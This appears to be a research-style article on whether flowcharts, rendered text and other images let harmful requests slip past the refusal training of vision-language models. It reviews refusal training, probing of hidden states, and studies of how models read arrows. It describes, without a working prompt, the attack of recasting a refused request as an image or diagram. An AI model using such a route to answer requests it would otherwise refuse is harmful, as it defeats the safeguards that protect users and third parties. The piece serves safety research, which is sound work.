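# Do diagrams and other structured images escape the safety training of vision-language models?

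## What would it mean for an image to bypass safety training?

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. It can describe photographs, transcribe scanned forms and explain charts, and it can also follow instructions that appear inside a picture. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in typed text. An image bypasses that training when a model refuses a typed request but gives a harmful answer when some or all of the same request is in a picture.

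*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from vision-language models, links the problem to "mismatched generalization", an earlier idea that a model's abilities can extend to kinds of input its safety training never covered. The paper also describes earlier work in which models answered harmful requests that researchers had turned into pictures of text. Flowcharts and other diagrams differ even more from typed sentences. Whether a model still refuses harmful requests in that form depends partly on how it processes images.

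### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from the vectors before it. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. For images, a separate network called the vision encoder usually produces the initial vectors.

Google's open model Gemma 3 is one example, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and gives each patch a vector. The encoder then passes information between the vectors, so that each comes to carry local detail and some of the global structure, according to the textbook account in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The model averages neighbouring vectors to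 reduce the total to 256, and a projector (here a single linear map) converts these to the width that the language model uses. The results are visual tokens, vectors that each represent part of the image and sit in the same sequence as the word tokens.

In the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the encoder turns an image $x$ into $V = f_V(x)$, the projector maps this to $\tilde V = P(V)$, and the language model receives the single sequence $[\tilde V; T]$, in which the visual tokens $\tilde V$ come before $T$, the vectors for the typed words. In Gemma 3 each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small arrowhead in a diagram shares its token with whatever else lies in that square. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that keeps more detail by merging only a two-by-two block of patch features into each visual token and by also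 feeding features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

Developers traditionally build such a system by attaching an encoder to an existing language model. The Qwen team first trained only the merger, their name for the projector, on about 67 billion tokens with everything else frozen. They then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same first step and explains that it lets the language model receive visual features "without disturbing the already learned capabilities" of the encoder or the language model. If the language model had already learned to refuse, refusal would be among those capabilities, and the model would have learned it before receiving any visual tokens.

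The alternative is native multimodal training, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines as training one model from scratch on images and text together. Some native models have no encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that multiplies each raw patch of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix, gives it a code for its two-dimensional position, and passes the result directly into the language model.

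The labels "native" and "adapted" are unreliable, though. Google calls the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, yet every version except the 12-billion-parameter one keeps a frozen vision encoder. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) counts Qwen3-VL as native, while *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) lists it as adapted. For understanding refusal, it is more useful to know when a model's training began to include images and whether its safety examples included any.

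*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) estimated how far learning from text carries over to image data, using models of up to 3.5 billion parameters. A token of plain text helped a model predict image captions about 0.013 times as much as a token of caption data did. For web documents that interleave pictures with prose, a token of plain text helped 1.34 times as much as a token of the interleaved data. These figures measure prediction error, so they are not direct evidence about refusal, but they suggest that transfer from text can be nearly complete or nearly absent, depending on the kind of image data.

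The distance between image and text tokens may also matter for safety. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that attached models whose image and text embeddings lie further apart are more likely to respond unsafely to harmful prompts.

### How a model learns to refuse

After pre-training alone, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Refusal "is not innate" (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*) and comes from a later stage of training on unsafe inputs.

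The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect ordinary requests with good answers, add harmful requests with refusals, and adjust the model to make each target response $y$ more probable given its request $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad \mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}.$$

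*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training mix is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Preference training goes beyond imitation by showing the model a better and a worse response to the same request. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared methods on three text-only models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of successful attacks on one benchmark fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with imitation and to 1.2% with a preference method. Both methods also increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On harmless prompts chosen to look risky, the refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with imitation and to 34.4% with the preference method.

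OpenAI has since moved away from plain refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage for GPT-5 that rewards each response by its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, $r = h \cdot s$. A model trained this way may give general guidance and withhold the dangerous detail. So a model that doesn't refuse has not necessarily bypassed its safety training, and a careful test has to judge what the answer contains.

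The imitation objective doesn't define harm, so the model learns whatever features of a request predict a refusal in the examples, and some of those features are shallow. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on boilerplate refusal statements encourages reliance on superficial cues. Yuan and colleagues describe a text-only case in which OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same pyrotechnic information. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one whose wording hinted at bad intent. A diagram that reduces a request to a few labels could remove the same sort of cue, in which case the failure would have little to do with vision.

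The training examples have mostly been text. D'Incà and colleagues note that unsafe multimodal data are substantially harder to collect, so vision-language models tend to inherit their safety from the underlying language model. The training data for Shieldstral, a classifier that screens content for other systems, include 45.2 million open-source text samples and 4.5 million multimodal ones, many of them built from general-purpose collections of safe images (*Shieldstral*, 2026). Public sets of unsafe images are fewer, smaller and narrower than those of unsafe text, and a language model cannot generate more images as it can text.

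Some safety training now covers images as well as text. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training set of 53,101 image-and-text requests, including 10,115 pairs in which the typed question stays the same and only the image determines whether answering is safe. The set is designed to keep models from overlooking a dangerous visual detail or treating a merely sensitive picture as proof of bad intent. Training with it raised the average safety score across eight benchmarks from 71.5 to 96.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 92.0 to 96.4 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Google reports minimal policy violations by Gemma 4 on both text and image inputs without external filters, but its summary does not break down the results by type of image.

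### Reading hidden states and changing them

Refusal rates alone cannot show why a model answered, so researchers look at hidden states. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer, for example the vector at layer 12 for the visual token that covers the first box of a flowchart.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether an arrow points from A to B or from B to A. Given a hidden state $h$, it outputs the label with the highest score in $Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and biases. A causal intervention changes a hidden state or a neuron's value to test whether the model's output changes. For example, researchers might replace a neuron's value during a harmful request with its average value on safe requests, then check whether the model becomes less likely to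 refuse.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. For example, in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) decoded the direction of an arrow from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B at better than chance. But when asked about the direction in words, the same model was right 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. In pilot runs, Yoshida and colleagues' probes scored almost perfectly at some positions by using only the colours present there, without locating the node. The team fixed this by adding diagrams in which the node was missing. In safety work, Li and colleagues warn that a probe separating harmful from harmless content may only have learned to detect weapons. They labelled their examples by whether the model refused or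 complied. A probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, since the property can be spread over several tokens or encoded in a way that no linear classifier can detect.

Interventions test causation more directly, but they need controls. Disturbing almost any neuron may shift the output a little, so Li and colleagues compared each candidate against 300 control neurons. They also had to account for self-repair, in which other neurons take over when one is silenced. Their first search found only 38–78% of the neurons they eventually confirmed, so stopping there would have missed part of the mechanism. Even if adding a vector makes a model refuse, its ordinary refusals may arise another way.

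### Four explanations of a bypass

A model might refuse a typed request but answer the same request when it is drawn as a flowchart. The table lists four possible explanations and the evidence that would support or weaken each.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unread structure: the model does not extract the relations that arrows and positions carry | Wrong answers about harmless diagrams with the same layout; no change in the answer when the arrows are reversed | The model restates the steps correctly and in order |
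| Unrecognised harm: the model extracts the relations but does not represent the request as harmful | Correct answers about the structure, while probes for harm fail on the diagram and succeed on the typed version | Hidden states separate harmful from harmless diagrams as well as they do for typed text, and the model's outputs depend on that signal |
| Untriggered refusal: the model represents the harm, but refusal does not follow | A strong harm signal beside a weak refusal signal; strengthening the refusal signal restores refusal of harmful diagrams and spares harmless ones | The harm signal is itself missing or weak |
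| Separate mechanism: refusal of images depends on different components from refusal of typed text | Disabling the components behind text refusals leaves image refusals intact, and the reverse also holds | The same intervention removes both kinds of refusal |

A model that cannot follow a diagram's arrows cannot properly carry out the instruction they convey, so if unread structure explains the bypass, the model's answers should be vague or muddled. A detailed answer with the steps in the right order is evidence against this explanation, unless the model inferred the topic from the labels and filled in the rest from its training. Reversing the arrows is a good way to tell these cases apart, because an answer based only on the labels should stay the same.

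The distinction between unrecognised harm and untriggered refusal only makes sense if a model can recognise harm without refusing. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on text that supports this, including work which found that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and further work that distinguishes the recognition stage of refusal from its execution. Researchers usually measure refusal with the refusal direction, the average difference between hidden states on refused and on answered requests. They need a separate measure for harm recognition, because a weak reading on the refusal direction could result from either unrecognised harm or untriggered refusal.

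The claim that models have a separate refusal mechanism for images is about refusals that do occur, so examples of bypasses cannot settle it. Researchers need images that the model refuses so they can test which components the refusal depends on. Li and colleagues' search for "safety neurons", neurons whose activity drives refusal, is a test of this kind. A separate mechanism is also compatible with the other explanations, since a weaker mechanism for images might fail because it doesn't recognise harm. Different explanations could also apply to different cases, as when the same model misreads a crowded flowchart but recognises the harm in a simple one and answers anyway.

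### Photographs, rendered text and diagrams

"Image" here covers at least three kinds of input, which require different things of a model. Photographs, and generated pictures that look like them, convey meaning through the things they depict. Rendered text is a picture of words, which someone could copy out in reading order without losing any of the request.

Copying out only the words of a true diagram loses part of its meaning. For example, if three boxes labelled "bake", "ice" and "cool" are scattered over a page and joined by arrows, only the arrows show whether the cake cools before or after the icing. A layout-carried instruction is one whose meaning depends on position, arrows or grouping as well as on the words. A complete sentence with a box drawn around it is still rendered text, even if it looks like part of a flowchart, so a study that uses such images tests whether the model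 can read.

Results from one kind of image may not hold for another. Li and colleagues paired images with a neutral typed question that asked for the steps of the activity shown, and all ten of their models refused harmful text rendered as an image more often than pictures of harmful scenes. They also tested blank images, noise and safe photographs, and rendered the text in standard, handwritten and poster styles, but like most safety studies, theirs included no diagrams. Yoshida and colleagues tested diagrams, both synthetic graphs and flowcharts, but their questions were about colours, shapes, counts and connections, and none asked for anything a model would refuse.

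## What can a diagram say that a sentence says differently?

A flowchart and a paragraph can contain the same instructions but require different work from the reader. The cognitive science paper *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains this difference by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

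A diagram for replacing a fuse might have three boxes, labelled "switch off power", "open panel" and "replace fuse". One arrow runs from "switch off power" to "open panel", and another from "open panel" to "replace fuse". The boxes can sit anywhere on the page because only the arrows fix the order. Two sentences give the same information: "Open the panel before replacing the fuse. Switch off the power before opening the panel."

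### Counting the steps

Larkin and Simon define a sentential representation as one whose elements form a single sequence, and a diagrammatic representation as one that organizes its elements by their location in a plane. A reader of a sequence searches down the list for matching labels, while a reader of a diagram can look at one location, find everything stored there, and then move to a neighbouring location.

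Suppose a reader wants to know what comes before opening the panel. The first sentence gives opening the panel as the earlier of two steps, so the reader goes on to the second, which gives it as the later step, after switching off the power. With the diagram, the reader finds the box "open panel" in one to three looks and follows the incoming arrow back to its source in one move. For a job this short, the diagram saves nothing over reading the two sentences.

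The saving comes with length. Imagine a procedure of $n$ steps, described by $n-1$ sentences that happen to stand in reverse order. A reader who wants the whole procedure has to search the list for each link, crossing off sentences as they are used up, and reads

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

sentences in all. The reader of the diagram follows $n-1$ arrows. For twenty steps that is 190 sentences against 19 arrows. If the sentences stand in working order, one pass is enough and the gap disappears.

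Larkin and Simon made a similar count for a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights. Both versions required the same seven inferences, but the reader of the sentences had to consider 138 elements, while the reader of the diagram moved from each rope or pulley to its neighbour with almost no search. The diagram also needed fewer labels. In a list, the reader can tell that two statements concern the same rope only from a shared name such as "rope Rp", whereas a drawing shows both facts at the rope. Similarly, the reader of the fuse sentences has to match two mentions of the panel, which the diagram shows as a single box.

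### Free rides and forced choices

The two fuse arrows also convey a third fact, that the power goes off before anyone replaces the fuse. No arrow joins those two boxes, but a reader can trace the path between them, or see the order at a glance if the boxes run from left to right in the order of the steps. In *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, Shimojima (2002) calls this a "free ride", meaning that someone draws the premises and then reads a consequence off the result without working it out separately.

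Shimojima's example is a table of six printers and six functions, with a circle wherever a printer has a function. Someone fills in the rows for three printers, one at a time, and then notices that one column is blank in all three rows. The blank cells show that none of those printers has that function, though no premise was about the three of them together. Shimojima calls this additional meaning "derivative" because the table's rules cover only single cells, and the meaning of a blank stretch of column follows from those rules.

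The same table can't express "exactly two printers have this function" and nothing more. Whoever fills it in has to choose which two and fill in every other cell too. With 36 cells there are $2^{36}$ possible tables, about 69 billion, and each corresponds to exactly one state of affairs. The sentence about two printers is true in $15 \times 2^{30}$ of those states, about 16 billion. Shimojima attributes both the free rides and the inflexibility to this one-to-one match between tables and states.

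Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander call this inflexibility specificity, and they built a general theory on it. *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (Stenning and Oberlander, 1992) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher George Berkeley. The word "triangle" covers every kind of triangle, but anyone who draws one has to make it equilateral, isosceles or irregular. Their later *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995) proposes that graphics "limit abstraction and thereby aid 'processibility'", meaning that a reader has fewer possibilities to keep in mind. They think reasoning with a diagram still takes inference, much of which happens while someone constructs the diagram, searches it and reads off the conclusion.

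Most real diagrams, such as flowcharts, are only partly specific. Three steps can go in six orders, and the arrows in the fuse example allow only one. If the author instead draws one arrow from "switch off power" to "replace fuse" and another from "open panel" to "replace fuse", replacing the fuse comes last, but the other two steps can go in either order. The author still has to put one of those two boxes to the left of the other or above it, and a reader may take that placement as meaningful.

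Interpreting a diagram requires knowledge of its notation, which Pineda, Lee and Garza, following Stenning and Oberlander, call the key in *Abstraction, Visualisation and Graphical Proof*. If the arrows in the fuse diagram meant "requires" instead of "then", the diagram would describe the opposite order. Pineda and colleagues also warn that a free ride can lead to a false conclusion when a spatial relation doesn't behave like the relation it stands for.

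### Reversing one arrow

Reversing only the arrow between "switch off power" and "open panel" makes the procedure dangerous without changing any of the words. The procedure now begins with opening a live panel, and the diagram doesn't show whether the power goes off before the fuse comes out. The correct answer to "what comes before opening the panel?" changes from "switch off power" to "nothing".

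A system that reads only the labels gives the same answer to both versions, so on a test where half the diagrams have the reversed arrow, it classifies no more than half of them correctly as safe or dangerous. It loses $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information, because the labels alone allow six possible orders and the original arrows specify one.

The same system could look competent on an ordinary test, since anyone who knows about fuses would guess the safe order from the words. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (2024) reports evidence of this effect from questions about the entities in diagrams and the relations between them. The models did consistently well on entities. They did significantly better on relations in real diagrams than in synthetic ones, and improved on the synthetic ones when the content matched things they could already know. Familiarity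 should have mattered less if they had been reading the relations from the diagrams.

Position is another possible shortcut. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander, 1995) discusses interviews with electronics engineers, who used lines in their circuit drawings to show connections, and position as a secondary hint about what belongs together. Plain text has only one dimension for showing both connections and grouping. Readers also tend to assume that a writer mentions events in the order they happened, so "jumped on his horse and rode into the sunset" suggests that the jump came first. Explicit lines can override what position suggests, and in the altered fuse diagram they have to, because the boxes are still in the safe order.

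So a test should move the boxes as well as reverse the arrow. The table gives the expected answers to "what comes before opening the panel?" In the original diagram, the boxes are in the safe order from left to right. The rearranged version keeps the original arrows but moves "open panel" to the far left.

| What the system uses | Original | One arrow reversed | Boxes rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
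| Labels and general knowledge | Switch off power | Switch off power (wrong) | Switch off power |
| Labels in left-to-right order | Switch off power | Switch off power (wrong) | Nothing (wrong) |
| Labels and arrows | Switch off power | Nothing | Switch off power |

All three systems pass on the original diagram, which is the kind most people would draw.

Larkin and Simon argue that people recognise relevant knowledge only when a situation comes in a form that matches the rules they have learned. For example, someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters. If a model learned which requests to refuse from typed sentences, its ability to recognise them may likewise depend on that form. It could then follow a harmful flowchart correctly without recognising it as harmful.

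That prediction depends on whether the model translates the diagram into something like text. Larkin and Simon deliberately set aside readers who convert a poor representation into a better one before solving the problem. A model that turned the fuse diagram into something like the two sentences, somewhere in its early layers, could apply what it had learned from text. A model that worked directly from the visual features would need separate training. Larkin and Simon thought such training could fix the problem, but only by teaching a whole new set of rules for the new form.

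### Does the theory fit a machine that receives patches?

Larkin and Simon wrote for "human or computer" readers, but their claims about which inferences are easy assume human vision. In a geometry problem, their program took 41 steps to add 78 elements that a person would see in the figure, such as segments, angles and triangles, and then five steps to finish the proof. They counted the 41 steps as almost no effort for a person looking at the drawing. This doesn't carry over to a vision-language model, because its vision encoder has to learn to extract the same elements from pixels.

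Search also works differently for a model. Visual tokens enter the language model as a single sequence, which makes them sentential by Larkin and Simon's definition. But they can also carry codes for their two-dimensional position, and each layer lets a token draw on any earlier token without going through the sequence item by item. This direct access removes much of the work of searching typed sentences, which was the work the pulley diagram mainly saved. The model still has to perceive the image, so the theory suggests that sentences may be the easier form for it.

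Pineda and colleagues argue that a two-dimensional medium can help a machine. In their example, the work of adding numbers written as tally marks on a single line grows in proportion to the numbers, while the work of adding decimal digits on a grid grows only with their logarithm, although the machine needs over 110 internal states to navigate the grid. The comparison changes the notation along with the medium, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the grid. It does show that a machine must be able to use a layout to benefit from it.

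Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, came close to a direct test of computational equivalence. They asked the model Qwen3.5-122B 720 questions about 240 public flowcharts, giving it either the image or a typed version of the source data behind it. The model answered 87% correctly from the typed version and between 27% and 29% from the images. The images also took more tokens per question, 6,423 against 1,169 for the typed version.

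However, the two versions did not contain exactly the same information. Many questions asked for the name of a relation that appears in the source data but not in the image. In 124 of the 205 questions about relation names, the expected answer was "connectedTo", which the model got right 123 times from the source and never from the image. So part of the gap comes from names missing from the image rather than from difficulty reading diagrams.

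Questions about which boxes lead into a given box, like the fuse question, don't ask for those names. The model scored 86% on these questions when given the source structure. In a separate condition, it transcribed each image into text without knowing the question, then answered from the transcription, and scored 25% on the same questions. Correcting badly formatted transcriptions raised the overall score by less than one point, which suggests that most of the problem was in their content or in how the model used them.

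Zhang and colleagues also reversed arrows, but in the typed structure rather than the pictures. The model gave its original answer only 3.5% of the time when they reversed an arrow that the answer depended on, compared with 92.4% when they reversed an irrelevant one. This is good evidence that the model follows relations once it has them in text, so its poor answers from images are unlikely to come from a general inability to reason about order. This fits with Yoshida and colleagues' finding that a smaller model could barely name the direction of a drawn arrow.

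Images do not always lower accuracy. On another set of flowcharts, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference, with 69.8% correct from the images and 67.7% from the source structure. On generated program flowcharts and logic circuits, the model scored almost perfectly from the image. On the public flowcharts, the gap between transcribed text and source structure grew with size, from 39 points for charts of up to ten boxes to 85 points for charts of 21 to 40. A three-box diagram like the fuse example is therefore a weak test of how models handle larger diagrams.

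Ando and Mineshima (2026) apply the human theory more directly in *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* They gave two models 285 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one version, each premise came with an Euler diagram, which shows sets as circles that overlap, contain one another or are separate. Such diagrams help people, but neither model scored higher with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.6% with sentences alone and 84.2% with the diagrams, and GPT-4o-mini scored 68.8% and 67.0%.

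In some of the syllogisms, it is easy to misread "all A are B" as "all B are A", much like reading an arrow backwards. People make this mistake less often when they have diagrams. Both models did worse on these problems with diagrams, but the reported percentages fit a set of only 19 problems, so the drops amount to two or three answers. Both models are also old, and they were always given the sentences too, so they could have ignored the circles. An earlier study by Ando and colleagues found that Euler diagrams helped the models it tested.

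Newer models do benefit from diagrams. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level physics problems, gave six models either an extra drawing of the physical process or an extra hint in words. The drawings raised every model's scores, by 1.7 to 5.5 points for reasoning steps and by 0.3 to 2.7 points for final answers. The hints changed the final-answer scores by at most half a point. But this difference can't show that the visual form helped unless the drawings and hints contained the same information.

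Adding text can also make a model rely less on a diagram. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could match assembly diagrams to video of the same steps. Adding text made the matching worse. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of the last token's attention on the diagram fell from 8.1% to 3.9%. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the diagram's influence on the final hidden state, measured by the similarity between vectors, also fell in three of the four models. A model may therefore read a flowchart differently when a typed question appears beside it.

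## Do models represent the arrows and positions in a diagram?

A model can follow an instruction conveyed by a diagram's layout only if changes to the layout, such as reversing an arrow, change its hidden states and those changes affect its answer. Yoshida and colleagues tested both conditions on the same diagrams. They found information about an arrow's direction inside Qwen3-VL-8B, but the model's answers about direction were little better than guesses.

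### Eleven questions about a five-node graph

Each synthetic diagram shows five nodes joined by arrows. Every node has a letter, one of eight colours and one of five shapes, and every arrow is solid or dashed. The letters don't stand for anything in the real world, so a model cannot infer the connections from background knowledge.

Yoshida and colleagues asked about eleven properties, each belonging to node A, the edge between A and B, or the whole graph. In-degree is the number of arrows entering node A, and out-degree is the number leaving it. A multi-hop path leads from A to B through one other node. The node count is the number of nodes labeled A, which can be more than one. The last column of the table shows the model's accuracy after the team trained the model's language component, but not its vision encoder, on 4,900 similar examples.

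| Property | Guessing (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node colour | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| Node shape | 20.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 |
| In-degree | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| Out-degree | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 |
| Edge colour | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| Edge style | 50.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 |
| Edge existence | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| Edge direction | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Multi-hop path | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
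| Node count | 20.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| Edge count | 20.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 |

A model can tell an edge's colour or style from any part of the line. To tell the edge's direction, the model has to find both ends, identify the nodes there and locate the arrowhead. Three other models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) scored between 49.5% and 50.0% on direction.

The team then trained linear probes to predict the same properties from hidden states. They trained one probe per layer at the image positions, in both the encoder and the language model, and a separate probe for each combination of layer and token in the typed question. They trained the probes on randomly arranged graphs and tested them on fixed arrangements that were new to the probes, with 100 test diagrams for each possible answer.

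Half of the training diagrams lacked the node or edge in question, and the probes also had to learn to label these "target absent". This guarded against probes that relied on local colour alone.

### Where the signals appear

Information about node A was easier to read from deeper layers of the encoder, and the best positions to read it from were close to the node. When the team moved node A to the other side of the diagram, these positions moved with it. The overall pattern also held for larger nodes and for graphs of seven nodes.

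Probes could read counts, by contrast, from almost every position in the later layers of the encoder, including the blank background. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the encoder may store information about the whole image in the background, since it has little content of its own. In LLaVA-1.5, even information about single nodes was easier to read from the background than from the nodes.

Edges were the hardest to decode. Most edge probes stayed near chance in the encoder, with only a few positions doing better, and accuracy at the image positions changed little across the language model's layers. But accuracy rose sharply at the tokens in the typed question that named the target nodes, and for edge direction it stayed high through the last layer. The language model probably gathers information from the relevant visual tokens once the question has named the nodes. Even at the question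 tokens, probes for paths did only slightly better than chance.

### Does the model use the direction signal?

Yoshida and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting a probe as successful if it beats chance and, for the image, reporting the best position in each layer. If a probe learned only that the edge was present and guessed its direction, its score on 200 test diagrams would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 100 independent positions would reach about 59% by luck. Neighbouring positions aren't independent, so the effect of luck should be smaller. Luck also wouldn't explain why accuracy rises at the words that name the nodes. The direction signal is probably real, but beating chance doesn't show that it is strong or that the model uses it.

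To test whether the model uses the information the probes detected, the team took every image position where a probe had beaten chance and replaced its hidden state with the average over all images and positions. This average keeps the layer's general statistics but removes information about the particular diagram. As a control, they made the same replacement at an equal number of random positions. Near the end of the encoder, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy on node shape by 55.7 points more than the random one did, and accuracy on edge colour by 32.9 points more. So the model relies on information at those positions when it answers questions about shape and colour.

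For edge direction, the difference in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.8. The model may still use the direction signal. Its accuracy started at only 53.9%, so the replacement could lower it by less than four points before it reached chance. The team also made the replacements only at image positions, whereas the clearest direction signal was in the question tokens.

The results for edge existence suggest that the method might not detect the use of edge information even in a better model. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 81.2% of those questions correctly, so its accuracy could have fallen substantially, but the targeted replacement never lowered it by more than 2.5 points relative to the control. The model was clearly using some information about the edge that the probes probably did not detect, perhaps because it was spread over several positions.

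In-degree provides the best causal evidence about arrows. Replacing the relevant positions halfway through the encoder lowered accuracy by 24.0 points more than the control did. But a model could beat chance on in-degree by counting all the lines that touch a node, without using the arrowheads, so this result doesn't prove that the model uses direction either.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that an arrow's direction reaches the language model. When the team trained only the language model, accuracy on direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. The encoder hadn't changed, so the visual tokens must already have carried the direction. Probe accuracy stayed largely the same, which fits the team's view that training mainly taught the model to use information it already had.

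Part of the gain could come simply from the model learning that "forward" means from A to B, because the direction question offered "forward" and "backward" as answers for the edge between A and B without defining them. The path question has no such ambiguity, and accuracy on it rose only from 55.9% to 59.1%. It reached 68.0% when the team also trained the encoder, so the original visual tokens may lack some of the information needed to trace a path. Repeating the replacement experiment on a trained model would be informative, because its accuracy on direction has room to fall by 20 points.

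Models may be weak on direction partly because their training text rarely mentions it. Yoshida and colleagues searched the text of LLaVA-1.5's public training data for descriptions of which way an arrow points, and found them in 0.03% of the pre-training examples and 0.10% of the instruction examples. They did not search the images or any other model's training data.

### The same tests on flowcharts

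The team repeated the experiments on flowcharts with ordinary text labels. Qwen3-VL-8B again did well on node colour (95.3%) and edge colour (78.6%), but it scored 50.0% on both direction and paths. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% when both answers are equally common, so Qwen3-VL-8B may not have been responding to the arrows. The targeted replacements changed its direction score by at most half a point relative to the control.

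The probes could still read every property, and this time they could read the edge properties in the encoder, before the language model received any input. In the typed question, however, they could read direction and edge existence only in the middle layers, and the signal had faded by the last layer. For these flowcharts, the model seems to have information about the arrow in its middle layers and to lose it before answering.

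This replication is narrow. For edge properties, the team built the training set from ten flowcharts and the test set from one, and every question was about the boxes "Return True" and "End". A probe could have learned a cue specific to that pair, such as an arrowhead touching the "End" box, that would not work for arrows in general.

### From a flowchart to text

Zhang and colleagues studied the problem through a model's outputs. Qwen3.5-122B answered 87.1% of their questions about public flowcharts correctly when given the source structure, but under 30% when given the images. It scored 22.8% when given text that it had extracted from the images earlier. A smaller model scored 21.8% from the same text, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to the larger model.

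Zhang and colleagues point out that the relation labels missing from the pictures don't explain all of this gap. On questions about which boxes follow a given box, which don't involve those labels, the model scored 94.6% from the source and 23.5% from the extracted text. Even these questions may not be entirely fair, because the source sometimes lists a box inside a container as connected to it.

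One example shows how a misread arrow produces a wrong answer. An insurance flowchart has arrows in both directions between "Underwriting" and "Legal Review of Claims". The extracted text kept only the arrow into "Underwriting", so when the model listed the steps that follow "Underwriting", it left out the legal review. In a library flowchart, the extracted text also had reversed arrows, but none was connected to the box the question was about, and the model answered correctly. The two extractions were equally accurate over each whole diagram. Across the full set, an exact match on the arrows relevant to a question predicted a correct answer better than an exact match on the whole diagram.

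On the largest charts, the model got no questions right when it answered from its first extraction, though it still did well when it answered from the source. The failure therefore seems to be in reading the image, whereas Yoshida and colleagues' results suggest that the model doesn't use what it has read. The two findings are compatible because the extracted text is itself an output, and an arrow missing from it could still be present in the hidden states.

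The same model scored almost perfectly on images of the generated program flowcharts, so the failure isn't general, either. The questions about those flowcharts were about the final value of a variable, and would be hard to answer without getting the order of the steps right. But that order may have been easy to infer from the position of the boxes and the program text. The public flowcharts differ from the generated ones in drawing style, content and type of question, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

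### Answers from background knowledge

A model can also answer correctly without reading the arrows, by relying on what the words mean. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, nine models had to pick the connected pair from four options. They averaged 58.9% when the arrows were placed at random and 70.9% when the arrows joined words of related meaning. However, knowing that two words are related doesn't reveal which way the arrow between them points.

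On real diagrams, accuracy on relations fell as the number of items grew, while accuracy on the items themselves stayed about the same. In a case study of a food web, a diagram of which animals eat which, GPT-4o correctly identified a predator and counted the food chains. It gave the same answers when the team removed all the arrows and when they replaced the arrows with random ones. The paper concludes that models' apparent success with diagrams is largely an illusion. However, the case study covers only one diagram and two questions, and the models date from 2024.

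*Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same group, tested 15 open models on diagrams from Wikipedia. On questions about relations, the models averaged 85.8% with the original diagrams, 84.2% with plain graphs of the same facts, and 91.4% with sentences. Some models were about as good at naming what a diagram contained when they received only the question and answer options, without the diagram. A high score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the diagram.

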